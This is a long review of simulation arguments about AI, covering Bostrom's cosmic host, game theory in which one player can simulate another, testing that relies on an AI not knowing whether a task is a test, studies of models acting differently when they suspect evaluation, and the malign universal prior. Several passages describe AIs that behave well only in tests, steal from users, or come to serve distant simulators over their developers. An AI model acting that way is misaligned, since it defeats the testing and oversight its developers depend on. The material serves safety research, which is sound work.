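The preservers and opponents in the earlier example would both save resources if they could agree on a demand and stop bidding against each other. The draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) considers whether powerful beings might reach such agreements on the largest scale. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos as a whole, which might include simulators, alien civilizations, superintelligent AIs or gods. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could.

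The host could use Nelson's method to influence places it doesn't control. Its members would predict how agents there behave, and let the prediction affect something those agents care about elsewhere. Bostrom allows that the members might be in open conflict, ignore each other or be fully united. They could become more united by predicting each other's choices and adjusting their own, or if advanced civilizations tend to develop similar values. Even enemies may support a common rule, as two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

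If such norms exist, the many-simulators objection is much weaker, because the AI only has to work out one set of demands. But Bostrom says little about what the norms would require, except that they presumably favour cooperation and respect for others' interests. They might not favour humanity. He suggests that if most members of the host are AIs that escaped their makers' control, and such AIs generally end up with the same goal, the host may prefer that humans fail to align their AI too.

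The 2026 forum post *What can we say about the cosmic host* divides Bostrom's case into five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Rationality is a useful basis for thinking about alien civilizations and superintelligent AIs.
2. Some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
4. Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to comply.
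5. A superintelligent AI could discover what they are.

The post gives reasons to doubt these five assumptions. For example, very different minds may be unable to predict each other well, and some civilizations may not care what happens elsewhere. If an AI gave each assumption a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%. That is still above the 9% at which an AI should give up one planet for a reward of ten, so doubts of this size don't defeat the argument unless the AI also expects opposing demands where the assumptions fail.

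The post also distinguishes norms from domination. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it isn't a norm. The post leaves simulations out of its analysis, but the distinction matters there because a simulator has complete power over its copies, and the copies can't make it follow any rule.

*Karma Tests* gives simulators a reason for restraint, since they may be simulated too. In its scenario, humans one day build simulations in which an agent believes it rules its whole universe. The simulators edit the agent's mind so that even mathematics and logic seem to show that it was bound to win. In one example, the rulers are old women who have mastered magic. Rulers who treat weaker beings kindly receive resources in the simulators' own world. Cruel rulers get less, but the simulators don't punish them harshly, because they might be facing a test themselves.

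Any group that fears total defeat has a reason to want such tests, since they give the eventual winner a reason to be merciful. The post's author hopes that an AI would spend a billionth of its universe on kindness in case it was being tested, which would be ten trillion stars out of 10²².

One commenter objected that a powerful civilization with no alignment problem left to solve would have no reason to run these tests, and that humans running them would be little evidence of how common they are. The author replied that even a remote possibility would be enough. This is right in one sense. Suppose an AI values resources linearly and would gain an amount equal to everything it can see by passing a test. It should give up a billionth of what it can see once the probability of tests that reward kindness exceeds the probability of tests that reward the opposite by one in a billion. But it is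 hard to see what evidence an AI could use to determine which of two remote possibilities is more likely when they differ by so little.

The guess is even harder if the simulators' world has different logic. The author argues that simulators who enjoy others' suffering should be rare, because evolution tends not to produce them. Matolcsi answers that beings in a world with different logic may not have evolved at all. He also thinks an AI might not be able to assume that simpler rules are more probable there.

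Matolcsi would start with simulators whose wishes are easier to guess. He suggests the first deals be among the human groups and AIs that win control in different branches of history since ChatGPT's release. These winners could then make deals with more distant groups, as long as each new group was an obvious next choice for everyone involved. Trade with beings whose logic differs from ours would come last, and he sees a decent chance that it wouldn't work at all.

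## Games in which one player can simulate another

The deals that Matolcsi discusses require each party to guess what distant strangers want. Guessing is much easier when one party has the other's program and can run it, and game theorists have proved precise results about such cases. In their examples, which involve savings accounts, an agent acts differently in the real world because someone may be running a copy of it. This is also a central feature of anthropic capture.

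Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, take an ordinary two-player game and give one player an extra option. For a cost c, that player can run the other player's program, see which action it will take, and then choose the best reply. Write u₁(a, b) for the simulator's payoff and u₂(a, b) for the other player's when the simulator takes action a and the other player takes action b. If the simulator pays to simulate, and a* is its best reply to b, then:

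- the simulator gets u₁(a*, b) − c;
- the other player gets u₂(a*, b).

The model assumes that the simulation is always accurate, even about choices the program makes at random, and that the program either can't tell it is in a simulation or can't react to it. It also assumes that the simulator always takes its best reply, which rules out threats that would leave it worse off if it carried them out.

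### Alice and the AI assistant

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take everything. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are:

| | The AI cooperates | The AI steals |
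|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bobble | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0 each | 0 each |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In this game, Bobble gains by stealing whenever Alice trusts it, so in every equilibrium Alice walks out and both get nothing.

Bobble then shares the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. It would be nice if Alice always checked and Bobble was always honest, but this isn't stable. If Bobble were certain to be honest, Alice would save the $7,000, and if she never checked, Bobble would steal. In the equilibrium that helps them both, Alice checks with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly, and Bobble instructs the AI to steal with probability 7%. Neither can then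 do better by changing:

- for Alice, trusting blindly is worth 25 × 0.93 − 100 × 0.07 = 16.25, and checking is worth 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25;
- for Bobble, honesty is worth 25, and stealing is worth 150 × 1/6 = 25.

On average, Alice is $16,250 better off than if she walked out, and Bobble is $25,000 better off.

Bobble's choice depends on the compliance condition again. If Alice checks, Bobble gains 25 by being honest, because she would otherwise walk out. If she doesn't check, Bobble loses 125 by being honest. Honesty is better when the probability of a check is above 125 / (25 + 125) = 5/6. Bobble knows that it is real, so this is the probability that a simulation takes place, not Bobble's credence that it is the copy. An AI that made the choice itself and wanted Bobble to profit would face the same condition if it chose one policy for both the sandbox and the real account.

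In this equilibrium, Alice simulates Bobble with probability 5/6 whenever a simulation costs between zero and $20,000, because this keeps Bobble indifferent between honesty and theft. Cheaper simulation reduces how often Bobble steals, from 19% of the time at $19,000 to 1% at $1,000. Above $20,000, Alice never simulates.

Being able to simulate Bobble's AI makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it, because there is also a bad equilibrium in which Bobble steals at least 72% of the time and Alice walks out without checking.

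### When simulation helps and when it hurts

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this example is typical of a class they call generalised trust games. A game belongs to this class if both players would do better than in any of its equilibria were the player who can be simulated to commit publicly to their best single action before the simulator moves. In these games, if simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, and the simulator's best replies never tie in a way that matters to the other player, some equilibrium with simulation is better for both players than every equilibrium without it.

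When simulating the other player lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly, equilibria also become easier to find in games with generic payoffs, meaning payoffs drawn at random so that ties have no chance of occurring. In every equilibrium of such a game, each player either takes a single action or randomizes between two. A computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the number of pairs of actions, while no known method is always this fast for games in general. If the payoffs can be anything, however, it is computationally hard even to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the old ones.

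Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose one player proposes a joint business that will earn each of them 100. The partner then locks the profits in an account with a four-letter password. If the proposer guesses the password correctly, the proposer gets 200 and the partner gets −10, but a wrong guess sends the proposer to jail, with a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the proposer doesn't guess, and the business goes ahead. If simulation were easy, the proposer could run the partner's program to learn the password and take the money. The partner expects this and refuses to join, so neither player earns the 100.

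In another example, the only loser is the simulator. The simulator chooses up or down, and the other player chooses left or right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Simulator 0, other player 3 | Simulator 1, other player 2 |
| Down | Simulator 2, other player 1 | 0 each |

Left is always better for the other player, so without simulation they choose left, and the simulator chooses down and gets 2. If simulation is free, there is a second equilibrium in which the other player chooses right, knowing that the simulator will see this and reply with up, which gives the simulator only 1. The other player benefits from being predictable, like the keeper who resolves in advance to switch off any AI that threatens him. A simulator that can foresee its target's choice may therefore adapt to the target.

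In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. In some other games, both players want simulation to take some resources, but not too many.

### Programs that toss their own coins

In the 2023 model, Alice can foresee exactly what the AI will do, even if it chooses at random. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), she learns only the probability of each action. For example, she might read in a robot's code that it will toss a coin, but she can't foresee how the coin will land.

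In their version of the trust game, Alice and Bob each earn $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates, and Alice loses $100,000 to Bob if it steals. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000. Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but one that cooperates 99% of the time would earn him more, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the cooperation rate to about 83.3%, where Alice gains nothing on average from trusting the robot. But then she can't recover the $2,000, so she has no reason to simulate. The only equilibrium is again for Alice to walk out.

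Simulation becomes useful if Alice has a safer way to trust Bob. Suppose she can trust him partially by registering the business somewhere with higher taxes and more secure banks, so that cooperation earns them $10,000 each and theft costs her only $25,000. Bob's robot now has to cooperate about 88% of the time, or Alice will choose partial trust over full trust. At 88%, full trust is worth about $5,900 to her, which is more than the simulation costs. If simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which both make a profit.

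The same paper proves that simulation of this kind can't make both players better off if the simulated player can see and respond to the simulator's move. If the partner's program picks its password using randomness that the proposer can't predict, simulating the program reveals nothing useful.

An AI with a private source of randomness might likewise spare humanity only as often as its simulators required. This is less of a problem for Nelson's simulator than for Alice, because the simulator rewards a copy after seeing what that copy did, whereas Alice has to hand over her savings before the real robot acts.

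### Simulations inside simulations

In all these games, only one side can simulate the other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, by Kovarik and colleagues, both players see the same simulation of themselves. Before two AI agents play a single prisoner's dilemma, a machine runs copies of them playing it and shows them the result on a screen.

One simulation isn't enough to make the agents cooperate. If simulated agents have no screen, an agent that sees a screen knows that the agent itself is real. Nobody will see its choice in time to respond, so it defects.

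The solution is to give the simulated agents a screen too, showing a further simulation whose agents also have a screen, and so on. To stop this going on forever, the machine has a small chance, say 1%, of not running the next simulation. The agents at the deepest level act without seeing anything. The agents one level up see what they did and act next, and this continues up to the real agents, whose actions alone determine the payoffs.

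Each agent knows how many simulations are below it but not how many levels are above it. Let p be the probability, each time, that the machine runs another simulation. However many simulations an agent has seen, the probability that it is real is 1 − p, and the probability that it is n levels below reality is pⁿ(1 − p). If p is 99%, each agent should be 99% confident that it is simulated.

Suppose both agents follow this rule: cooperate unless one of the simulations on the screen shows a defection. Let mutual cooperation be worth 3 to each agent and mutual defection 1, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Following the rule after seeing only cooperation is worth 3. Defecting is worth 5 if the agent is real, but if it is simulated, the agents above will see the defection and defect too, so the real agents will get 1 each. Defecting is therefore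 worth

5(1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p.

With p at 99%, this is only 1.04. Cooperating is better whenever p is above 50%.

This is also how cooperation works when people play the same game repeatedly, and Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two situations are equivalent. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and reality to the last. The probability that there are exactly k levels, counting reality, is pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p). In an infinitely repeated game where each round counts p times as much as the one before, the k-th round has the same share of the total weight. Any strategies therefore produce the same expected payoffs in both settings, and the same strategies are equilibria.

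The proof relies on these conditions:

- every simulated situation looks exactly like the real one;
- only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs;
- the agents see the results of all the simulations below them before they act.

The probability of another simulation doesn't have to stay constant. A similar result holds if a human has to pull a lever to start each simulation and gradually loses patience, as long as the process is certain to end eventually.

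A known limit on the number of simulations is more serious. If the machine can run at most three, an agent that sees three simulations on its screen knows that it is real, so it defects. An agent that sees two knows that any agent above it will defect regardless of how the simulated agent acts, so it defects as well. The same reasoning applies to agents that see one or none. With a known limit, defection is therefore the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, though some other games allow better outcomes.

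### Which outcomes can the agents sustain?

Because of the equivalence, the folk theorem for repeated games also applies here. If a combination of average payoffs can be reached by mixing outcomes of the original game, and it gives each player more than the others could limit that player to, then some equilibrium produces it when p is close enough to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this covers every reachable combination that gives both agents more than 1.

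Many of these equilibria are unfair. One agent could insist on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations on the screen is a multiple of ten, and threaten to always defect if the other resists. With p at 99%, the exploited agent averages about 2.7 and the other about 3.2, but the exploited agent still prefers this to mutual defection. Defecting at every level is also still an equilibrium, so shared doubt about being simulated doesn't by itself lead anyone to cooperate.

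Kovarik and colleagues expect the machine to improve outcomes in practice, because all players have to agree to use it and would refuse if they expected to lose by it. This is a reasonable argument for two companies whose AIs are negotiating. It doesn't apply to a target of anthropic capture, because a simulator that already has the target's program, or can reconstruct it, doesn't need permission to run copies.

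The result also avoids some of the disputes about capture. Dr. Evil surrenders because he fears being tortured as a copy, but that threat wouldn't sway an agent that cares only about the real world. In recursive joint simulation, the agents care only about the real world, and a simulated agent cooperates because the agents above it are watching. Its action causally affects theirs, so the argument doesn't depend on what you should do in Newcomb's problem.

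Most of the disagreement about self-locating belief is also irrelevant. For any given number of simulations on the screen, at most one level has an agent who sees that number and has to choose, so the self-indication assumption gives the same probabilities as the self-sampling assumption with the narrowest reference class. A wider reference class can give different probabilities, because it can favour possible worlds in which the agent has fewer decisions to make.

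### Do AI agents have better grounds for doubt than people?

Kovarik and colleagues think AI agents have reason to doubt that their setting is real. For humans, the case for such doubt rests on speculation about what advanced civilizations build, whereas developers routinely run AI agents in copies of the settings where they will later work. An agent could be justified in this doubt even if it never considers the question, and programmers could write that kind of reasoning into a rule-based agent by hand.

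They therefore ask which agents developers can put in a simulation that the agents can't distinguish from reality, not whether such simulations are possible in general. In practice, the agent has to be advanced enough to do the task but simple enough not to notice the simulation.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) suggests that developers should perhaps build powerful AI systems to doubt whether their setting is real. It uses the term "self-indication uncertainty" for an AI's awareness that copies of it could be running in tests, in real use or on a hacker's computer. If a deployed AI thinks it may still be in a test, it may obey a command to shut down, because if it disobeyed in a test, it would lose the chance to pursue its goals in the real world. If it thinks it may be on a hacker's computer, it may take extra care before doing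 something drastic, such as disabling part of an electrical grid.

Critch and Krueger also point out that an AI able to ask whether it is in a test may find out, and then behave well only in tests. They add that copies may differ slightly, so whether two systems count as the same agent may be a matter of degree.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a developer who can't punish a possibly misaligned AI or restrict what it can do. The developer can only test the AI and keep it from knowing whether a task is a test or real. In this model, with enough tests, the developer can detect misaligned AIs, or make them behave once deployed, as reliably as desired.

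The number of tests could affect how an AI behaves. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI values being deployed and behaving well at 1, being deployed and misbehaving at 10, and not being deployed at 0. The developer runs n tests and deploys the AI only if it behaves in all of them. If the AI expects to behave on every other occasion, its credence that the current task is a test is n / (n + 1). Misbehaving loses it 1 in a test and gains it 9 in deployment, so it behaves if there are more than nine tests. An AI that misbehaved at random on a tenth of occasions would have a 12% chance of passing twenty tests.

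In this model, the developer can make the AI behave after deployment by committing to a testing scheme in advance. Without that commitment, testing can still detect a misaligned AI, but only if it can't be sure which tasks are tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that real safety testing relies on the same assumption.

### How models behave when they suspect a test

Current language models can often distinguish evaluations from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge which of the two transcripts came from. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions said they were in real use still estimated a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated. Text in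 the style of AI researchers raised such estimates by 13% to 27%.

This suspicion can change what models do. *A testable framework for AI alignment* cites stress tests in which Claude was told to consider first whether it was being tested, and misbehaved less when it concluded that it was. That is only a correlation, but other researchers have manipulated the belief directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to show a particular marker behaviour in evaluations. Telling the model in its instructions that it was being evaluated made the marker more common, and telling it that it wasn't cut the marker to nearly zero. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that adding the internal signal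 for "evaluation" at a single layer in each of three models barely changed their behaviour, with shifts of at most 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These experiments show that models can behave differently when they suspect a test, but not that they reason about distant simulators. A model may simply have learned how its developers like it to behave in tests, without weighing the probability of a simulation against what it could gain or lose. The paper on sycophancy suggests that models may misbehave in tests because they think researchers want to see it. Li and colleagues mention that a model might instead misbehave because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. In that case, making it more confident that it was simulated would make it less careful, unless it also expected the simulator to reward good behaviour.

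## Simulators and the universal prior

A simulator can influence an AI that expects no reward at all, if people act on the AI's predictions. Matolcsi gives an example in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*. Humanity has built an Oracle that always honestly tries to make the most accurate prediction. A neighbouring alien civilization demands territory. People ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the decision ten years later if they go to war, and if they give in. By any normal calculation, war looks better, because humans would win and the demands are unjust. But then the Oracle considers that it may be in a simulation.

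Suppose the Oracle thinks it is 90% likely to be in a simulation, and expects the simulators to turn any war into a disaster. It will then forecast at least a 90% chance that the President will regret going to war. If the Oracle is actually in base reality, people there read the forecast and decide against war. The simulators have changed a decision without offering the Oracle anything, because it only wants to be accurate.

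Matolcsi thinks this simple version contains most of what matters. But the debate began with the universal prior, a mathematical rule for prediction that lets us ask how much weight the simulators would get and why.

### A weight for every program

Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior in the 1960s as a starting point for predicting any sequence of data. If a fair coin toss determines each bit of a computer program, the chance of producing a particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the chance. The universal prior gives a string of data the sum of these chances for all the programs that output it.

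To predict the bit after 0101, you discard the programs whose output doesn't start with 0101, then compare the total weight of those that output 0 next with the total weight of those that output 1 next. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes this method as a theoretical ideal for predicting sequences generated by a computable process. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, mentions two well-known problems with it. The weights depend on the choice of universal machine, which is roughly a choice of programming language, and no computer can calculate them exactly.

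The shortest program for a task may also work indirectly. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) imagines a version of the programming language Python in which you have to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put it in a piece of text and use a single command to run that text as ordinary Python. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts our world might produce a different world whose inhabitants predict ours.

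### Christiano's argument

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that this makes the universal prior "malign", meaning that agents with their own aims control a large part of its weight. His argument has six steps:

1. Some very short programs describe whole universes with simple laws. Intelligent life evolves in some of them and gradually takes control of its surroundings.
2. The inhabitants work out their own physics and find that it is simple. They realize that a short program describes their universe, so its output has a large weight in the universal prior.
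3. The program must also specify which part of the universe to output, such as the state of one location at regular intervals. The inhabitants work out which locations are simplest to specify and take control of them.
4. They simulate other civilizations, look for some that use the universal prior to make important decisions, and choose a sensor there to imitate.
5. They send accurate predictions of that sensor's readings through the locations they control, so their program stays in the running while others drop out.
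6. When a decision they care about arrives, they send a false prediction that will lead to the result they want.

The simulators could gain a lot. Xu suggests that a civilization might use the universal prior to decide which program to run next, and the simulators could get it to run one that contains them.

One objection is that a program that predicts accurately and then starts to mislead must be longer than one that stays accurate. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and that the inhabitants decide when to mislead, so the switch isn't written into the program.

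### Counting the bits

Two kinds of program can predict the readings of a camera on Earth. A direct program contains the laws and starting conditions of our universe, plus instructions for finding the camera and decoding its signal. A simulators' program contains those of the simulators' universe, plus instructions for reading a channel they control. Its weight in the universal prior also depends on what the simulators choose to do. If there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that they try to send the camera's readings through that channel, the program's weight falls by about as much as if it were ten bits longer.

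The table gives invented figures for the two programs.

| | Direct program | Simulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 15 bits |
| Where to read the output | 250 bits | 5 bits |
| Chance that the simulators try | None needed | 10 bits |
| Chance that they choose our camera | None needed | 600 bits |
| Total | 650 bits | 630 bits |

The figure of 600 bits assumes that the simulators choose a universe and a sensor at random, favouring simple ones just as the universal prior does, but ignore all data that nobody uses for an important decision. If they considered all data, they would choose our camera with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁵⁰ and have no advantage. In an online discussion, Christiano gave the illustration that only one string of data in a quadrillion might be worth influencing. Ignoring the rest makes the simulators a quadrillion times as likely to choose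 ours, which saves about 50 bits. Christiano calls this the "anthropic update". The direct program can't save these bits, because it has to pick out the camera from everything else in the universe, important or not.

The simulators' program is 20 bits shorter, so it has 2²⁰ times the weight. Both programs have predicted every reading so far, so the evidence doesn't change these odds. When the time comes to decide, the predictor favours the simulators' false prediction by about a million to one.

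On these assumptions, the details of our own universe cancel out, and the result depends on four quantities:

- U, the bits needed for the simulators' laws and starting conditions;
- C, the bits needed for their output channel;
- T, the bits lost because they may not try;
- A, the bits they save by ignoring unimportant data.

The odds in the simulators' favour are 2 to the power of A − U − C − T. Here the exponent is 50 − 15 − 5 − 10 = 20.

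Nobody can estimate these quantities to within 20 bits. Xu bases one estimate on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. He guesses that it would take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading the output. If this replaces the 20 bits for U and C in the table, the simulators' program becomes 88 bits longer than the direct one, and the odds against the simulators are about 3 × 10²⁶ to one.

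Xu still expects the simulators to have considerable influence. He suggests that they would save 30 to 40 bits by concentrating on the one universe in a million or a billion whose version of the prior favours them, and on the one decision in 1,000 that is important. He also argues that the observations leading up to such a decision would contain at least a million bytes, so even 1,000 bytes to describe the simulators' universe would be small by comparison. But a program much shorter than a million bytes might produce the same observations directly.

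The simulators can't mislead the predictor often, however large their advantage, because each program drops out once people see that it was wrong. With a 20-bit advantage, they can make one false prediction to which the predictor assigns odds of a million to one in favour. Alternatively, they could put half of their remaining weight on a false prediction at each of twenty decisions, and the predictor would give each one a probability of about one half. By the end, the direct program would have about as much weight as the simulators' remaining programs. But one false prediction may be enough if it leads people to do something irreversible.

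### Copies in a universe like ours

The simulators' universe doesn't need simpler laws than ours. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a version of the argument by Wei Dai in which two universes have the same laws but may have different starting conditions. People in one of them, Predictoria, use the universal prior. A civilization in the other, Adversaria, has colonized its universe and runs a trillion exact reconstructions of Predictoria, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments.

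A program for the real Predictoria has to specify the laws, the starting conditions and the position of a planet. A program for one of the reconstructions has to specify the laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and the position of that reconstruction. If each reconstruction's program is about as long as the original's, the trillion reconstructions together have about a trillion times the original's weight, the same as a single program 40 bits shorter would have. How much extra copies count therefore depends on the length of the instructions for finding each copy, rather than on the choice between SSA and SIA as in the earlier calculations.

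Dai assumes that civilizations like Predictoria's fairly often turn into civilizations like Adversaria's. If only one in 1,000 did, the advantage would fall from 40 bits to 30.

He adds that Adversaria can stop each reconstruction soon after interfering and start a new one from the undisturbed history. Predictoria would then have as much reason to expect interference after a thousand normal years as on the first day. Wyeth replies that a program must also specify the moment of interference, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. These moments become rarer over time, so the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. But he accepts that the possibility could affect its predictions for many years, especially around important moments.

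Wyeth had thought that if the best method of prediction gives simulators a large weight, people should also expect to be simulated, so nobody is attacking the predictor. He partly changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Before it sees any data, a reading could as easily come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust as from a robot's camera. The direct program has to use bits to rule these out, while Adversaria avoids most of those bits because it is interested only in decision makers. People who build a predictor already know that it is running on a computer. On this view, part of the simulators' advantage comes from a gap in the method, and a better method would remove that part.

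### Redirecting a goal

An AI's false belief about where its data come from can also change what it tries to do. Yudkowsky called this "probable environment hacking" in 2016. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* applies the idea to goals that refer to the causes of an AI's sense data.

For example, developers might build an AI to do what its programmers really want, and have it identify the programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could then simulate 999 copies of the AI. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be the original or any of the copies, it is 99.9% confident that its keystrokes come from inside a simulation. The superintelligence decides what the people at the simulated keyboards want, so the AI ends up serving the superintelligence. It still has the goal its developers gave it,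 but it has changed its mind about who its programmers are.

Yudkowsky expects this to work by default if three conditions hold:

1. The AI reasons about the causes of its sense data using naturalized induction, which treats the reasoner as part of the physical world, or something similar.
2. The AI thinks that distant superintelligences probably care what happens in its part of the universe and use logical decision theories, a family that includes updateless decision theory.
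3. Beliefs about the environment can redirect the AI's goal.

The second condition matters because the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence. A superintelligence that uses a logical decision theory may treat its choice as linked to the AI's prediction of that choice, and so have a reason to run the copies.

Yudkowsky suggests three safeguards. Developers should probably try to stop an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences unless they intend it to act with full autonomy. They should also be wary of designs in which a belief about the environment could by itself cause a catastrophe, and should include a check that depends on something the AI senses directly. The programmers can still press a real switch even if a distant superintelligence changes what the AI believes about them. Finally, developers could add alarms that go off when the AI begins to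 imagine superintelligences planning to manipulate it.

In the comments, Christiano thought it was futile to try to stop sophisticated AIs from considering such scenarios, but he was optimistic about simpler solutions. If an AI makes only a few errors because it thinks it is simulated, people can correct them and limit the damage, as long as a few errors can't be disastrous. He warned that the errors might occur in every prediction system at once and continue until a person stepped in. An AI that was 99.999% sure it was simulated could make tens of thousands of errors, but Christiano would blame this on poor learning, because the AI should have learned to stop predicting that it was in a simulation after being wrong a hundred times.

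Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied that the belief might not be an error. A superintelligence needs little compute to simulate an early AI, so a million copies may really exist. This is a good objection to safeguards that remove only false beliefs, which would do nothing if the copies exist. It doesn't affect Christiano's point that an AI in base reality can learn from its wrong predictions, though learning comes too late if the first error is irreversible.

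### Can the simulators control the output?

One critic objected to the third step of Christiano's argument. In the usual mathematical model, a program writes its output where the inhabitants of its universe can't see it, and the instructions for writing that output are separate from the laws the inhabitants can discover. For every program that outputs 1 when a location is in a certain state, there is an equally simple one that outputs 0 instead. The inhabitants therefore can't find out what their actions will cause the program to output.

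Christiano replied that the simulators can try many channels at once. They could arrange star-sized clumps of matter into a pattern, control the highest-energy events in the universe, or build a quadrillion cameras. He compared this with the direct program, which has to find a camera that nobody designed to be easy to find. For illustration, he supposed that a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all possible rules for reading a universe would pick out one particular camera on Earth, and a fraction 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ would pick out the highest-energy events. The simulators would then have a 400-bit advantage at this step.

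The critic answered that effort can't help people who know nothing about which rule applies. Christiano seems to have the better argument about locations, since a conspicuous signal fits more reading rules than an obscure one. The code is a harder problem, because the simulators have to guess how a rule translates what it finds into 0s and 1s. If the only doubt is whether the rule reverses the whole signal, they have to guess one bit, but a complicated code could require them to guess hundreds.

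The critic also doubted that a civilization would try to mislead anyone. It might think that it existed only because someone was running its program to make predictions, and that a false prediction could end its world. Christiano thought the attempt would require a tiny share of the civilization's resources. Even if there were just a 1% chance that it would try, its weight would fall by only about seven bits.

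### Limited computing power

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), nostalgebraist questions whether simulators could do the necessary research. Their universe is the output of a program, so they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. They could only study people who use an approximation that a computer can run.

If a civilization's prediction method runs many programs, one of them may be the program for the simulators' own universe. To simulate this civilization in full, the simulators would then have to simulate themselves, along with much that they don't need. Their simulation would therefore run more slowly than their own world, and by the time it reached the moment when the civilization reads their output, that moment would already be in their past.

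One commenter replied that influencing a process doesn't require running all of it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust and exploit the other experts' weaknesses without creating a copy of the government and the other nine experts. Another commenter pointed out that a computer can approximate the universal prior from below by running more programs for longer. A civilization with too little computing power would never run the simulators' slow program long enough to get any output, so the program wouldn't affect its predictions, but the simulators could influence a civilization with vastly more computing power, which could run the program to the end. Nostalgebraist doubted that this kind of approximation helps much, because there is no general way to know how close it is to the prior.

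The example of the experts answers the problem of self-simulation if the simulators can predict a civilization's important decisions by reasoning about it. But nostalgebraist also objects that anyone who needs an answer in a reasonable time will use a method that favours fast programs. A program that has to produce galaxies, evolve life and wait for a civilization to do its research is extremely slow, even if it is short. The simulators therefore have little weight in practical methods, even though they can analyse them. They can influence the ideal prior, but they can't calculate it.

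### Rival simulators and refusal

If many civilizations try to influence the same prediction, their efforts might cancel out. Xu replies that a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that one simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior. Civilizations with different values may also care about different decisions. Even a hundred equally powerful groups with opposing aims could agree to each act with a probability of 1%, giving each a fair chance of getting everything.

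Wyeth thinks such agreements would be hard to reach, because the groups live in computable universes and may be unable to predict each other. But even if their predictions cancelled out, the forecast wouldn't be accurate. Suppose the simulators have a million times the weight of the direct program, and half of that weight is on a 0 and half on a 1. The predictor then gives each answer about a 50% chance, whatever the direct program predicts. This differs from equal and opposite rewards, which leave an AI free to follow its original plan.

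A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that the target could adopt a policy of never doing what such simulators want, which would remove their reason to try. The keeper's policy towards the boxed AI uses the same idea. Another commenter objected that an agent has to form beliefs about its situation before it can apply any policy, and those beliefs come from the prior. That seems right about an Oracle that only makes predictions, since it doesn't decide whether to comply, though the people who consult it do. Xu points out that if every civilization refused to use the universal prior out of mistrust, nobody would gain by manipulating it. But some civilization might start using a close approximation before anyone noticed the problem.

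### Do practical learners resemble the universal prior?

No developer will run Solomonoff induction exactly, so the practical risk depends on whether real systems have the same weakness. Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to neural networks, which also favour some patterns over others before they see any data. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that a large enough convolutional network could have this weakness, since it could simulate something like the Game of Life. Such a network reuses the same learned weights many times. Christiano thinks a network that never reuses weights is probably safe, because each additional step of computation then requires more weights to be set correctly.

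A review of Xu's post argues that the weakness requires an AI that prefers simple explanations, judges theories by how well they explain its own observations, and can reason about which civilizations are likely to run simulations. The AI doesn't have to use Solomonoff's rule. The review gives the example of a godlike being whom wizards summon to save their world. The being soon understands that world's laws, but it wonders why it is itself and not a wizard or a milkmaid. A simulation explains this better than the laws do, because simulators would have a reason to focus on the being's point of view. The being therefore sets out to serve the simulators.

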